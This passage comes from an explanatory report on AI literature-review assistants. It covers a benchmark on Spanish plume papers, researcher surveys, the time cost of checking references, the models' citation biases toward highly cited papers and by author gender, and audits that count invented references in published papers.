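Access was unusually important in this task because the search had to find every paper containing a certain phrase, whereas researchers normally want papers on a subject. Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, probably far from the abstract. A search by meaning would be unlikely to return them, and few reviewers would mind their absence. The 18 central articles matter much more for an ordinary review. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of those in the first searches, so the tools missed central articles as well as passing mentions.

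Al Kalbani and colleagues tested the versions available in July and August 2026, so their results do not measure what researchers had in 2025. The coding agents of 2025 ran on older models and would probably have done no better at the same task. Paywalls and scanned pages stop old and new models alike, so a researcher who used Claude Code or Codex in 2025 without a library login would almost certainly have missed many articles for the same reasons. Bot blocks may have been different in 2025, because a website can change its rules at any time.

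### The "missing middle"

In August 2026, Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine published the essay *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* in the Chronicle of Higher Education. According to Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*, they argue that AI tools can't access many papers published between the 1990s and the early 2020s, so an AI-written review has a "missing middle" and can't show how its field developed. As Al Kalbani and colleagues describe the claim, such reviews cite a few founding papers from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onwards, with little in between.

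The Spanish plume articles are a good test because the full list is known. Before the login, the five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onwards (78%) but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). This fits Poe and Dryer's claim, though almost half of the articles from the middle period is far from "little". Only four of the 102 articles are older than 1995. The tools found two of them, the 1968 article that first described the plume and the 1986 article that made its name popular. This also fits the claim, but four articles are too few to confirm it.

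The results with library access only partly support the explanation that the agents missed older articles because they lacked a subscription. With access, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards, so its preference for recent work almost disappeared. Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles, compared with 93% of the recent ones. Something else was keeping older articles from Claude Code, and the test does not show what it was.

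### Reading all 102 articles

For the next test, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, so access to the articles was no longer a problem. Each tool had to build a table with one row per article and 17 columns, including how the article used the term and a supporting quotation with its page number. The tools had no web access. A program then searched the PDFs for every quotation.

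| Measure | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central articles recognised, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions misjudged as central, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 34 (40%) | 65 (77%) |
| Quotations that match the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Exact quotations on the stated page | 100 | 98 | 42 |

Codex recognised all 18 central articles, but it called 84 of the 102 articles central, and a tool that called every article central would also have found all 18. Agreement with the human review, corrected for chance, was slight, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09 for both Codex and NotebookLM and 0.34 for Claude Code. A reviewer who relied on Codex's table would think that researchers had discussed the plume in depth more than four times as often as they had.

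Part of the disagreement could come from the standard. Schultz and his co-authors had judged which articles contained a real discussion and which only a passing mention, and Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every departure from those judgments as an error. Other experts might classify a few articles differently, but hardly 66 of them.

The tools made this mistake even when their quotations were exact. Codex copied every sentence correctly and gave the right page each time, but misjudged the sentence's role in the article. A person has to check that judgement, although a program can check the copying in seconds.

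The tools also made opposite mistakes on the same question. According to the human review, seven articles describe a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex marked one of the seven and no others, while NotebookLM marked six of the seven and 33 others. The team could score only four of the 17 columns against the human review, because the original database did not record the rest.

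### Two experts rate the written reviews

The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles under ten themes, such as where the plume's air comes from and where researchers disagree. The prompt required them to cite a source and page for every claim, use no outside knowledge, and call something a consensus only if the articles showed one.

Schultz, the original review's lead author, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher at the University of Washington who had not worked on the review, rated the results for each theme. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which text.

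| Tool | Schultz: accuracy | Schultz: insight | Schultz: all five qualities | Anderson-Frey: accuracy | Anderson-Frey: insight | Anderson-Frey: all five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight, although Schultz rated Claude Code's text almost equally on both. Anderson-Frey called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". Schultz compared them to the work of undergraduates who don't answer the question.

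The experts disagreed on the best tool. Schultz ranked Claude Code well ahead and Codex last, while Anderson-Frey narrowly ranked Codex first. They gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Schultz's ratings were almost a point higher on average. Schultz knew the articles better than anyone, but he may have favoured a text that resembled his own review. Two raters and one text per tool are too few to rank the tools reliably. The gap between accuracy and insight is better supported because both experts saw it in all three texts.

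The prompt partly explains that gap. Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that its rules penalised unsupported statements and never rewarded a justified interpretation, so the safest course was to report what the articles said. They tested no other wording. But *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) found a similar weakness with a much simpler request. It had Claude 4, a model from 2025, rate a set of papers for relevance and write a three-page review of the best ones. The review looked competent at first but was general, with no quotations, few statistics and no page references. The Spanish plume texts show that a more demanding prompt can get a model to provide page references and sources. Neither study found a prompt that reliably produced insight.

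All three tools described more agreement among researchers than the articles justify, although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus without evidence. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus". This is a serious fault in a literature review, because readers often consult one to learn which questions are still open.

Checking citations alone would not have caught some of the errors. One text described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of warm air, as bringing cooler air. Another called the plume a warm, moist layer, repeating a mistake in several of the articles. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The experts who preferred OpenScholar's answers to human ones after a few minutes' reading could easily have missed such errors.

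Both of NotebookLM's direct quotations were faulty. It attributed one to a published article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The other had the wrong page number. Codex used no direct quotations, and all the Claude Code quotations that Schultz checked were accurate.

Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 central ones, but citing more articles did not mean it chose them better. Codex cited 27 articles, 13 of them central, and left out four of the six articles from 2020 onwards that used the plume as part of their argument. Claude Code's text was also about twice as long as either of the others, which gave it more room for insight and, as Schultz remarked, more chances to be wrong.

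The last of the ten themes was gaps in the research. NotebookLM repeated four that the articles had named. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, and several came close to the recommendations in Schultz's review, such as tracing the air's path across many events. All three tools strayed into subjects wider than the Spanish plume. Finding gaps was the tools' most promising result but also the hardest to interpret, because four of the ten themes in the prompt reflected concerns from the original review and so gave the tools some guidance. The review had also been public for more than a year, so the models could have learned its recommendations in training.

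## How many researchers use the assistants, and what they gain or lose

By 2025, more than half of the researchers in the large surveys used AI, and perhaps a third used it to find papers. Most of that third seem to use it alongside keyword search rather than instead of it. Researchers say AI saves them several hours a week, but they spend part of that time checking its output.

### Who asked, and what they asked

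Most of the large surveys come from companies that sell journals, databases or AI. *Nature*, whose owner Springer Nature sells journals, surveyed postdoctoral researchers in 2023, and *How ChatGPT is transforming the postdoc experience* (Nordling, 2023) reports their answers about chatbots. Elsevier, which sells journals and Scopus AI, has also run surveys. *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey* (The Decoder) covers the first, and *Elsevier reports* (Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology) covers the one from 2025.

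The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* gives early results from Wiley's 2024 survey, and Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* gives those from 2025. Wiley also sells journals and has an agreement to supply full text to Consensus. The main academic survey is *LLMs as Research Tools*, by Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024). Several of them work at Ai2, which makes Asta.

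| Survey | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | June to July 2023 | 3,838 postdocs | 31% used chatbots for work; of these, 63% refined text and 29% found or summarised literature |
| Liao and colleagues | November 2023 to April 2024 | 816 published authors | At least occasionally, 49% used language models to seek information and 45% to edit |
| Elsevier | December 2023 to February 2024 | 2,999 researchers and clinicians | 31% used AI for work |
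| Wiley | 2024 | The first 1,043 of nearly 5,000 researchers | 45% used AI in their research |
| Wiley | 2025 | More than 2,400 researchers | 84% used AI at all; 62% used it for research and publication tasks |
| Elsevier | 2025 | About 3,200 researchers | 58% used AI; 61% used it to find recent research |

Reported use depends heavily on who answered and what the survey counted. Liao and colleagues found that 81% of their respondents had used a language model somewhere in their research, while Elsevier found that same winter that only 31% of its respondents used AI for work. Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors with verified profiles on Semantic Scholar, and fewer than 1% gave usable answers. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and 40% of those who named their field were computer scientists. Elsevier's sample included clinicians, who may have had less use for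 the tools.

Repeated surveys by the same company are a better guide to the trend, although the mix of respondents may change between them. In Wiley's surveys, the share of respondents using AI for any purpose rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and the share using it for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. In Elsevier's surveys, the share using AI rose from about a third to 58% over a similar period.

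### Finding papers and editing text

In 2023, researchers used chatbots much more for their own writing than for other people's papers. In a *Nature* survey, about 20% of all postdocs surveyed, including those who didn't use chatbots, said they refined text with one, and only about 9% said they found or summarised literature with one. Mushtaq Bilal, a postdoc in comparative literature whom Nordling interviewed, found even the 9% worrying, because chatbots invented papers and untrained users could waste a lot of time on them.

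Liao and colleagues asked respondents how often they used language models for six kinds of task. Seeking information was slightly more common than editing, but that category is broader than finding papers and could include asking a chatbot to explain a statistical method. The most common single task, though, was fixing grammar or awkward phrasing, which almost half of respondents had done.

In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 58% of researchers used AI, and the most common use, at 61%, was finding recent research. The 61% can't be a share of all respondents, but if it is a share of AI users, about 35% of respondents used AI to find new papers. That is roughly four times the figure in *Nature*'s 2023 survey of postdocs, but the two surveys covered different people, and *Nature* asked only about chatbots.

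Counting the disclosures in published papers wouldn't show how many researchers use the assistants. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) describes an Oxford University Press survey of about 2,600 researchers, nearly three-quarters of whom saw a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use when submitting a paper.

### Has keyword search gone away?

A researcher who answers yes in any of these surveys may still start every search in PubMed. Query logs are more informative about how people search. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) compared 258,935 queries to Ai2's Asta, made between February and August 2025, with conventional searches on Semantic Scholar. Asta had two tools at the time: PaperFinder, which returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA, which writes a report with citations.

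The average query was about 5 words long on Semantic Scholar, 17 on Asta's PaperFinder and 37 on Asta's ScholarQA. People who pasted in whole paragraphs of their own drafts raised the Asta averages. Short keyword queries such as "piracetam efficacy" were still the most common type on both Asta tools, and they remained common among experienced users. Many people evidently used the assistants as they would a conventional search engine.

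Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) describes other users who gave Asta tasks that a keyword search handles badly. One half remembered a paper and described its argument in conversational language. Another entered the DOIs of three papers and asked for the latest advances in their fields. In these cases, the assistant adds to what a researcher can look for and doesn't replace an earlier kind of search.

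Haddad and colleagues can't say what the same people did elsewhere, and their data cover only users who agreed to share their queries. They found that the average query on Semantic Scholar, the conventional engine, grew from 4.8 words in 2022 to just over 6 in 2025, possibly because people had become used to chatbots. But 98% of the Semantic Scholar queries in the study were in keyword style.

Interviews give a better idea of how researchers combine AI assistants with conventional search. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who used AI for research writing, in fields from biology to English. They often used ChatGPT or Gemini to get an overview of a subject, then a second tool to check the output and sometimes a third to draft text. One checked ChatGPT's answer by copying a title from it into Google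 Scholar to see whether the paper was real. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, and it included only people who had already chosen to use AI.

OpenAI's records are much larger but less specific about searching. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), written by three OpenAI employees, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing together made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. This figure doesn't show how many of these scientists had moved their searches to ChatGPT, because using it to read a paper is different from using it to find one.

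### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, gives the largest recent estimate of time saved. The 637 scientists it surveyed in the United States and Britain reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and they cover every use of AI, including coding, data analysis and preparing manuscripts. Literature reviews could account for only a small share. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI. Google sells the Gemini models, so it has an interest in a high figure. Wiley's respondents were similarly positive in 2025, when 85% said AI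 had made them more efficient, although respondents expected less of it than a year earlier.

According to Hall, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the size of this "verification tax" was one of the findings that surprised him most. He doesn't expect it to disappear as models improve, because expert judgement and repeating experiments are part of the scientific method.

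Faster work at the start of a project can also create a queue later. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the previous two years, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist who reviews the literature in a week instead of a month may just join the laboratory's waiting list sooner. In a systematic review, the later stage is mostly checking.

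Measured times are much scarcer than reported ones. Haddad and colleagues recorded a median session of 4 minutes on PaperFinder and 8 minutes on ScholarQA, including typical waits for an answer of 34 seconds and about two minutes, respectively. These figures don't show how much time the tools saved, because nobody timed the same people doing the same task with keywords. Bencze and colleagues did time both methods, but ChatGPT's far quicker search missed more than half of the papers, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Better evidence comes from data extraction, where participants in the SciDaSynth study worked faster and still produced good data.

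### The cost of checking 60 references

The value of an assistant's list depends on how thoroughly the researcher checks it. Suppose a doctoral student needs 60 references for a background chapter. Finding them by keyword search and looking at every abstract would take ten hours. With an assistant, the student could find and sort 60 references in one hour. That would save nine hours, but the student would not have checked any of the references yet.

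net saving = hours by keyword search − hours with the assistant − (references × minutes per check ÷ 60)

| What the student checks | Minutes per reference | Total checking time | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper exists and its details are right | 1 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| The abstract also fits the claim | 3 | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| The full text also supports the claim | 8 | 8 hours | 1 hour |

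The student breaks even at nine minutes per reference. If six papers fail the last check and the student spends ten minutes replacing each by keyword search, the last hour saved is lost too. Chatbots get references wrong often enough that everyone should do at least the first check.

The last row is unfair to the assistant, however, because it compares a checked list with an unchecked one, which accounts for most of the apparent loss. A student who finds papers by keyword has seen only the abstracts, and would also need five extra minutes per paper to confirm a claim in the full text. That adds five hours to the keyword search, for a total of 15, while the assistant's list takes nine hours including all the checks. The student therefore saves six hours with the assistant when both lists are checked equally carefully.

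The scientists in Google's survey seem to do less than the checking needed in the last row. Just over half of those who saved time spent a quarter or less of the saved time on checking. A quarter of the student's nine hours is about two and a quarter minutes per reference, which is enough to look up a title and skim an abstract but rarely enough to find a particular result in the full text. The comparison is loose because the survey covered all kinds of AI output, some of which, such as a predicted protein function, need an experiment to check.

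A sensible compromise is to check all 60 abstracts and read the full text only for the claims the chapter depends on. If there are 15 such claims, checking takes four and a quarter hours, and the student keeps more than half of the time originally saved.

### What researchers may lose

Researchers also learn a subject by searching for papers and deciding which ones matter, so faster searching could leave them knowing less. Two sets of experiments in settings other than research suggest that this risk is real. Spatharioti and colleagues (cited in Haddad and colleagues) found that people using AI search for decision-making tasks were faster than those using conventional search, but relied too much on its answers when those answers were wrong. Melumad and Yun (2025) found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries knew it less deeply than people who used ordinary web search.

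Most of the participants in these experiments were not researchers, and none of the tasks was a literature review. A specialist knows enough to doubt a strange claim and has a professional reason to open the paper. A student new to a field is more like the participants, and students also most need to learn from the search.

The Asta records come closer to real research, though they measure clicks rather than what users learned. On ScholarQA, the rate at which users clicked on the evidence behind a citation rose by 27% between their first and fourth queries, apparently because they had learned that they could check the report's claims. On PaperFinder, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same number of queries. Haddad and colleagues think the summaries in the list had given users enough context. Summaries make it easier to reject an irrelevant paper, but a user who cites a paper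 after reading only a generated summary has skipped the reading that would expose an error.

The researchers whom Nogueira and colleagues interviewed rarely let a model draft a literature review by itself, and one said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." They also described a problem with using chatbots only to polish writing. When a model rewrites a paragraph, it can blur technical distinctions or move a citation from the claim it supports to a different one. This can leave a claim with the wrong citation even if the researcher found and read every paper by hand.

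Many researchers benefit greatly from help with their English. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, non-native English speakers used language models for editing significantly more than native speakers did. Respondents overall rated editing as the most beneficial and least risky use. They saw nearly as much benefit in seeking information but considered it much riskier, and some feared that relying on the models would make researchers less diligent and less skilled.

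## Which papers the assistants favour

If an assistant cites 25 papers, a researcher who checks them all learns nothing about the many others it left out. A paper can be left out because the index lacks it, its full text is behind a paywall, the ranking puts it too low, or the model tends to cite other papers when it writes.

### How a paper gets into a report

Ai2 Asta finds its sources by sending two queries to Semantic Scholar, according to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa. One searches abstracts, including those of subscription papers, and returns up to 20. The other searches passages from open-access full texts and returns up to 256. In their tests, a typical report started from about 249 passages and 11 abstracts. These searches can find a subscription paper only by its abstract, but they can return several passages from an open-access paper. Asta can also cite a paper mentioned in one of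 its chosen passages, which favours papers that other researchers already cite.

Citation counts can directly affect a paper's ranking. Semantic Scholar favours close title matches and recent, highly cited papers, and OpenScholar gives extra weight to citations when it reranks. If a ranking added 0.05 to a paper's similarity score for every tenfold increase in citations, a paper with a similarity of 0.80 and 1,000 citations would score 0.95. A newer paper with a similarity of 0.88 and ten citations would score 0.93 and rank lower, even though it fits the question better.

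Google Scholar also tends to rank highly cited papers first, so students who read only the first page of results were seeing mostly famous papers long before 2022. Reviewers who screen every record from a Boolean search avoid this bias, but they can still miss papers that the database doesn't index.

### What Asta cited

On October 29, 2025, and again on November 2, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research on science itself, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. Asta's reports cited 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second.

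Whether Asta cites a particular paper depends partly on chance. The share of first-round references that reappeared four days later ranged from 34.2% (13 of 38, for a question on whether open-access papers receive more citations) to 95.5%. Half of the reports also cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant, so selection continued after the search.

In the first round, 56 of Asta's references had more than 100 citations each, but 28 had none. The journal *Scientometrics*, the open-access journal *PLoS ONE* and the preprint site arXiv together supplied 29% of the references. *Scientometrics* is an obvious source for these questions, but the other two cover many subjects.

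Ai2 also publishes counts of what Asta has cited for all its users, a total of about 4 million citations. The ten most-cited sources, led by arXiv and *PLoS ONE*, are all free to read. They are also very large, which explains some of their lead, and the counts can't show how much free access adds. Of the publications cited, 55.2% date from 2020 or later.

### What a model cites from memory

A model without search relies on what it retained from training, which favours papers that are free to read and widely discussed. Naser found that 77% to 92% of the real references from ten such models were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of all published research. The median real reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the four fields tested had 50 to 100. These comparisons exaggerate the models' bias, because human authors also cite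 well-known papers more often than average ones.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, compared GPT-4o's suggestions with the reference lists of published papers, a fairer baseline. They gave it the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Roughly 90% of these were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share for the papers' own references.

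Part of this gap could arise because models get the details of obscure papers wrong more often, so fewer of those references count as real. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited references from each human list. GPT-4o's still had more citations. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on papers from four AI conferences. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same preference for highly cited papers, even after adjustment for year, title length, number of authors and place of publication.

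Measured by embeddings, the references GPT-4o suggested were about as close to each paper's topic as the paper's own references, although only 8.8% of the suggestions that exist were in the paper's list. GPT-4o's suggestions might suit a student who wants the standard works in a field, but a specialist will already know most of them.

The preference for highly cited papers also affects how a text handles disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the sentences containing citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements with references. For citations serving the same purpose, the models chose papers that had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those in the original sentences. In the original papers, 19% of citations disputed a work or contrasted it with the paper's own, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' replacements.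 When the original sentence was critical, the replacement supported the cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases.

Human authors tend to aim their criticism at recent, less-cited papers, which models are less likely to have memorised. The 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so some of the newest work could not have been in that data. This probably explains part of the models' preference for older papers, but not their milder tone. A literature review written this way would leave out some of the disputes its readers need to know about, as the Spanish plume texts did.

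### Choosing from the same list

A search engine can supply papers that the model can't recall, but the model still chooses which ones to cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated that choice in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one, then invented new author names, reassigned the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short texts. For each text, the model received 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten.

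If a model had favoured no paper over another, its 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of its citations. The actual share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2% across the models. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times. The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied ones, and rewording the abstracts made little difference.

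The models also largely chose the same papers, whichever company had made them. A researcher who asks a second company's assistant to fill gaps left by the first will therefore get less variety than expected. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. But in trial runs without the ten-paper limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism, so asking for every relevant paper on a list, instead of the best ten, may avoid much of the problem.

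Eight specialists chose from 53 of the same lists and showed no comparable preference. Their 12 most-chosen papers received 18.9% of the citations, compared with 18.7% expected from random choice. But one specialist completed 41 of the 53 lists, and all the papers were on one topic, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

The invented surnames slightly affected GPT-5 mini's choices too, although Alemohammad and colleagues had assigned them at random. *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested the effect of names directly, using 660 papers from 22 fields. Four models received each paper's title and abstract with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works that the paper cited, and chose the ten most relevant. The same work appeared with only male author names in some lists and only female names in others, so any consistent difference had to come from the names.

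The published score is (m − f) ÷ (m + f), where m and f are the rates at which a model chose works with male and female names. A score of 0.031 means the model chose works with male names about 6% more often than works with female names. The table converts the average scores this way.

| Model | Lists with mostly male names | Lists with mostly female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Male names chosen 6% more often | Male names chosen 4% more often |
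| GPT-4o-mini | Male names, 2% | Male names, 2% |
| Claude Haiku | Male names, 3% | Female names, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet | Male names, 4% | Female names, 4% |

GPT-4o favoured male names in both male-majority and female-majority lists, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority. GPT-4o-mini's differences were mostly not statistically significant. When a list had equal numbers of male and female names, no model showed a significant preference.

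These effects are too small to notice in one list of ten references, but they could add up over thousands of reviews. Telling the models not to favour men or the majority barely helped. A developer could remove the cue entirely by hiding the authors' names while the model judges relevance. The experiment didn't include people doing the same task, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than researchers, who also cite women's papers less often than men's.

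### The human baseline

Sahu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it rated 51% of authors' own references as at least moderately relevant (3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5), a far smaller share than for the best AI rankings.

The human lists aren't necessarily worse, because authors also cite papers for methods, tools and origins. One paper on recognising the stages of an operation from video cited ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Another, on the safety of language models, cited the software library PyTorch. Both references got a 1, but they are normal in this field, and removing them would hide what the authors had used or built on. Few human references were wholly off the subject. About 38% got a 2, which means the subject is secondary in the cited work, and only about 10% got a 0 or 1.

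The test also suited the AI rankings. The judge and the ranking models both used the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of the candidate. A ranking that puts similar papers first will do well with a judge that scores similarity. Sahu and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings, and they describe relevance to the topic as only one aspect of a good reference list.

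They also report that citations to the writers themselves or a direct co-author were 2.5 times as common in the human references as in the strongest AI ranking, although their formal definition counts only works that share an author with the citing paper. Including works by other people who had published with those writers brings the shares to 12.2% for the human references and about 7% for the best AI rankings.

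Self-citation explains almost none of the difference in relevance. The judge gave references with a shared author an average of 56 out of 100, compared with 51 for all human references, so removing them would slightly lower the human score. Researchers often build on their own earlier work, which makes the earlier paper relevant. An assistant can still help authors who mostly know papers from their own circle. Algaba and colleagues also found fewer self-citations in GPT-4o's lists, and the models tested by Liu, Chen and colleagues cited people further from the authors' network of collaborators.

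### What researchers read and cite

In the experiments above, no researcher could reject the models' suggestions. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied real use and found the opposite tendency. They analysed 246 million views and downloads on arXiv from before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. After the change, compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing opened books 26.3% more often and chose slightly newer papers with fewer citations.

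Kusumegi and colleagues also compared authors' references before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. These authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and no more highly cited. This is weaker evidence about literature tools, because an author may have used a chatbot only to polish the English. The Bing comparison is more direct, but it doesn't show which visitors used the chatbot. The data end in June 2024, before deep research modes existed, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the changes.

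Search could explain the difference from the laboratory results. Without it, GPT-4o can cite only works from its training data, while Bing could lead users to a chapter in a long book or a new paper. Researchers also choose which results to open.

### Whether AI narrows science

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to identify research that involved AI among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations. But AI use is also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

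Hao and colleagues studied the use of AI in scientific research, not literature tools specifically. Their study covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, as Physics World reports. It counts any type of AI, back to early machine learning, as Zhao (2026) explains in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*. A biologist who trained a program to classify cells in 2005 would count as an AI user, but one who found papers with Elicit in 2025 and then ran an ordinary experiment probably would not. The first version of the study was posted in December 2024, before most deep research tools appeared.

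Other kinds of AI can have the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold gave researchers information about proteins that few people had studied, whereas a literature assistant can only find published work.

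## Invented references in the published literature

Tests of chatbots measure how often models invent references, but not how many of these end up in print, since authors, reviewers and editors may catch some first. Two large audits from May 2026 counted invented references in the published literature. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their rates for biomedical papers published in 2025 differ about thirtyfold.

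### Counting titles that match nothing

Yin and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Two hold mostly preprints: arXiv and bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology. SSRN holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, and PubMed Central holds the full text of biomedical journal articles. The audit had four steps:

1. A program searched for the title of each reference in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them.
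2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. After another search, 1.54% were still unmatched.
3. The program looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. The team compared the share still unmatched with the share before researchers began using language models.

The fourth step is necessary because some real references never match, for example when no database lists the work. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022, so the team treated any later increase as invented references. As a hypothetical example, if 1.00% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.39% in August 2025, an estimated 0.39% would be invented. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't show which ones.

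By August 2025, the estimate for the four archives had reached about 12,700 invented references a month. The data stopped there, and the total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December. Yin and colleagues consider it a lower bound. It could be too low partly because the third step accepts a title if several papers already cite it, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can count as real.

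### Checking references one by one

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. It covered 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, the team followed each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared the record with the reference. If the two disagreed and no major database listed the cited title, the team treated the reference as suspect. A language model and human checkers then removed false alarms.

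The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Researchers probably wrote many of the 2026 papers months earlier, so the 2026 figure is weak evidence about the newest models.

The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Fabricated references are particularly harmful in reviews because many readers use a review's reference list to find the original studies.

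### Why the two counts differ

The *Lancet* figures are rates per paper, so they must be converted to rates per reference before they can be compared. The audit checked 97.1 million references, or about 39 per paper, and affected papers had an average of 1.44 invented references each. If those averages held in every year, one affected paper in 458 is equivalent to 1.44 invented references in about 18,000, or one in 12,500.

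| Audit | Archive | Period | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | SSRN | August 2025 | 1 in 52 |
| Yin and colleagues | arXiv | August 2025 | 1 in 256 |
| Yin and colleagues | PubMed Central | August 2025 | 1 in 370 |
| Yin and colleagues | bioRxiv | August 2025 | 1 in 476 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, open access | 2025 | About 1 in 12,500 |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, open access | Early 2026 | About 1 in 7,600 |

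Much of the gap could come from the roughly 28 million references, 23% of the total, that the *Lancet* audit skipped because they had no usable identifier. Invented references are probably more common in that group, since a made-up DOI often doesn't resolve. The group would account for the whole gap if about 1.2% of its references were invented, which is plausible given that the rate on SSRN is 1.9%.

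The *Lancet* audit could also have missed invented references among those it did check. According to *Practical Neurology*, its validation tested whether the flagged references were invented, but not how many invented references the audit had missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its AI method.

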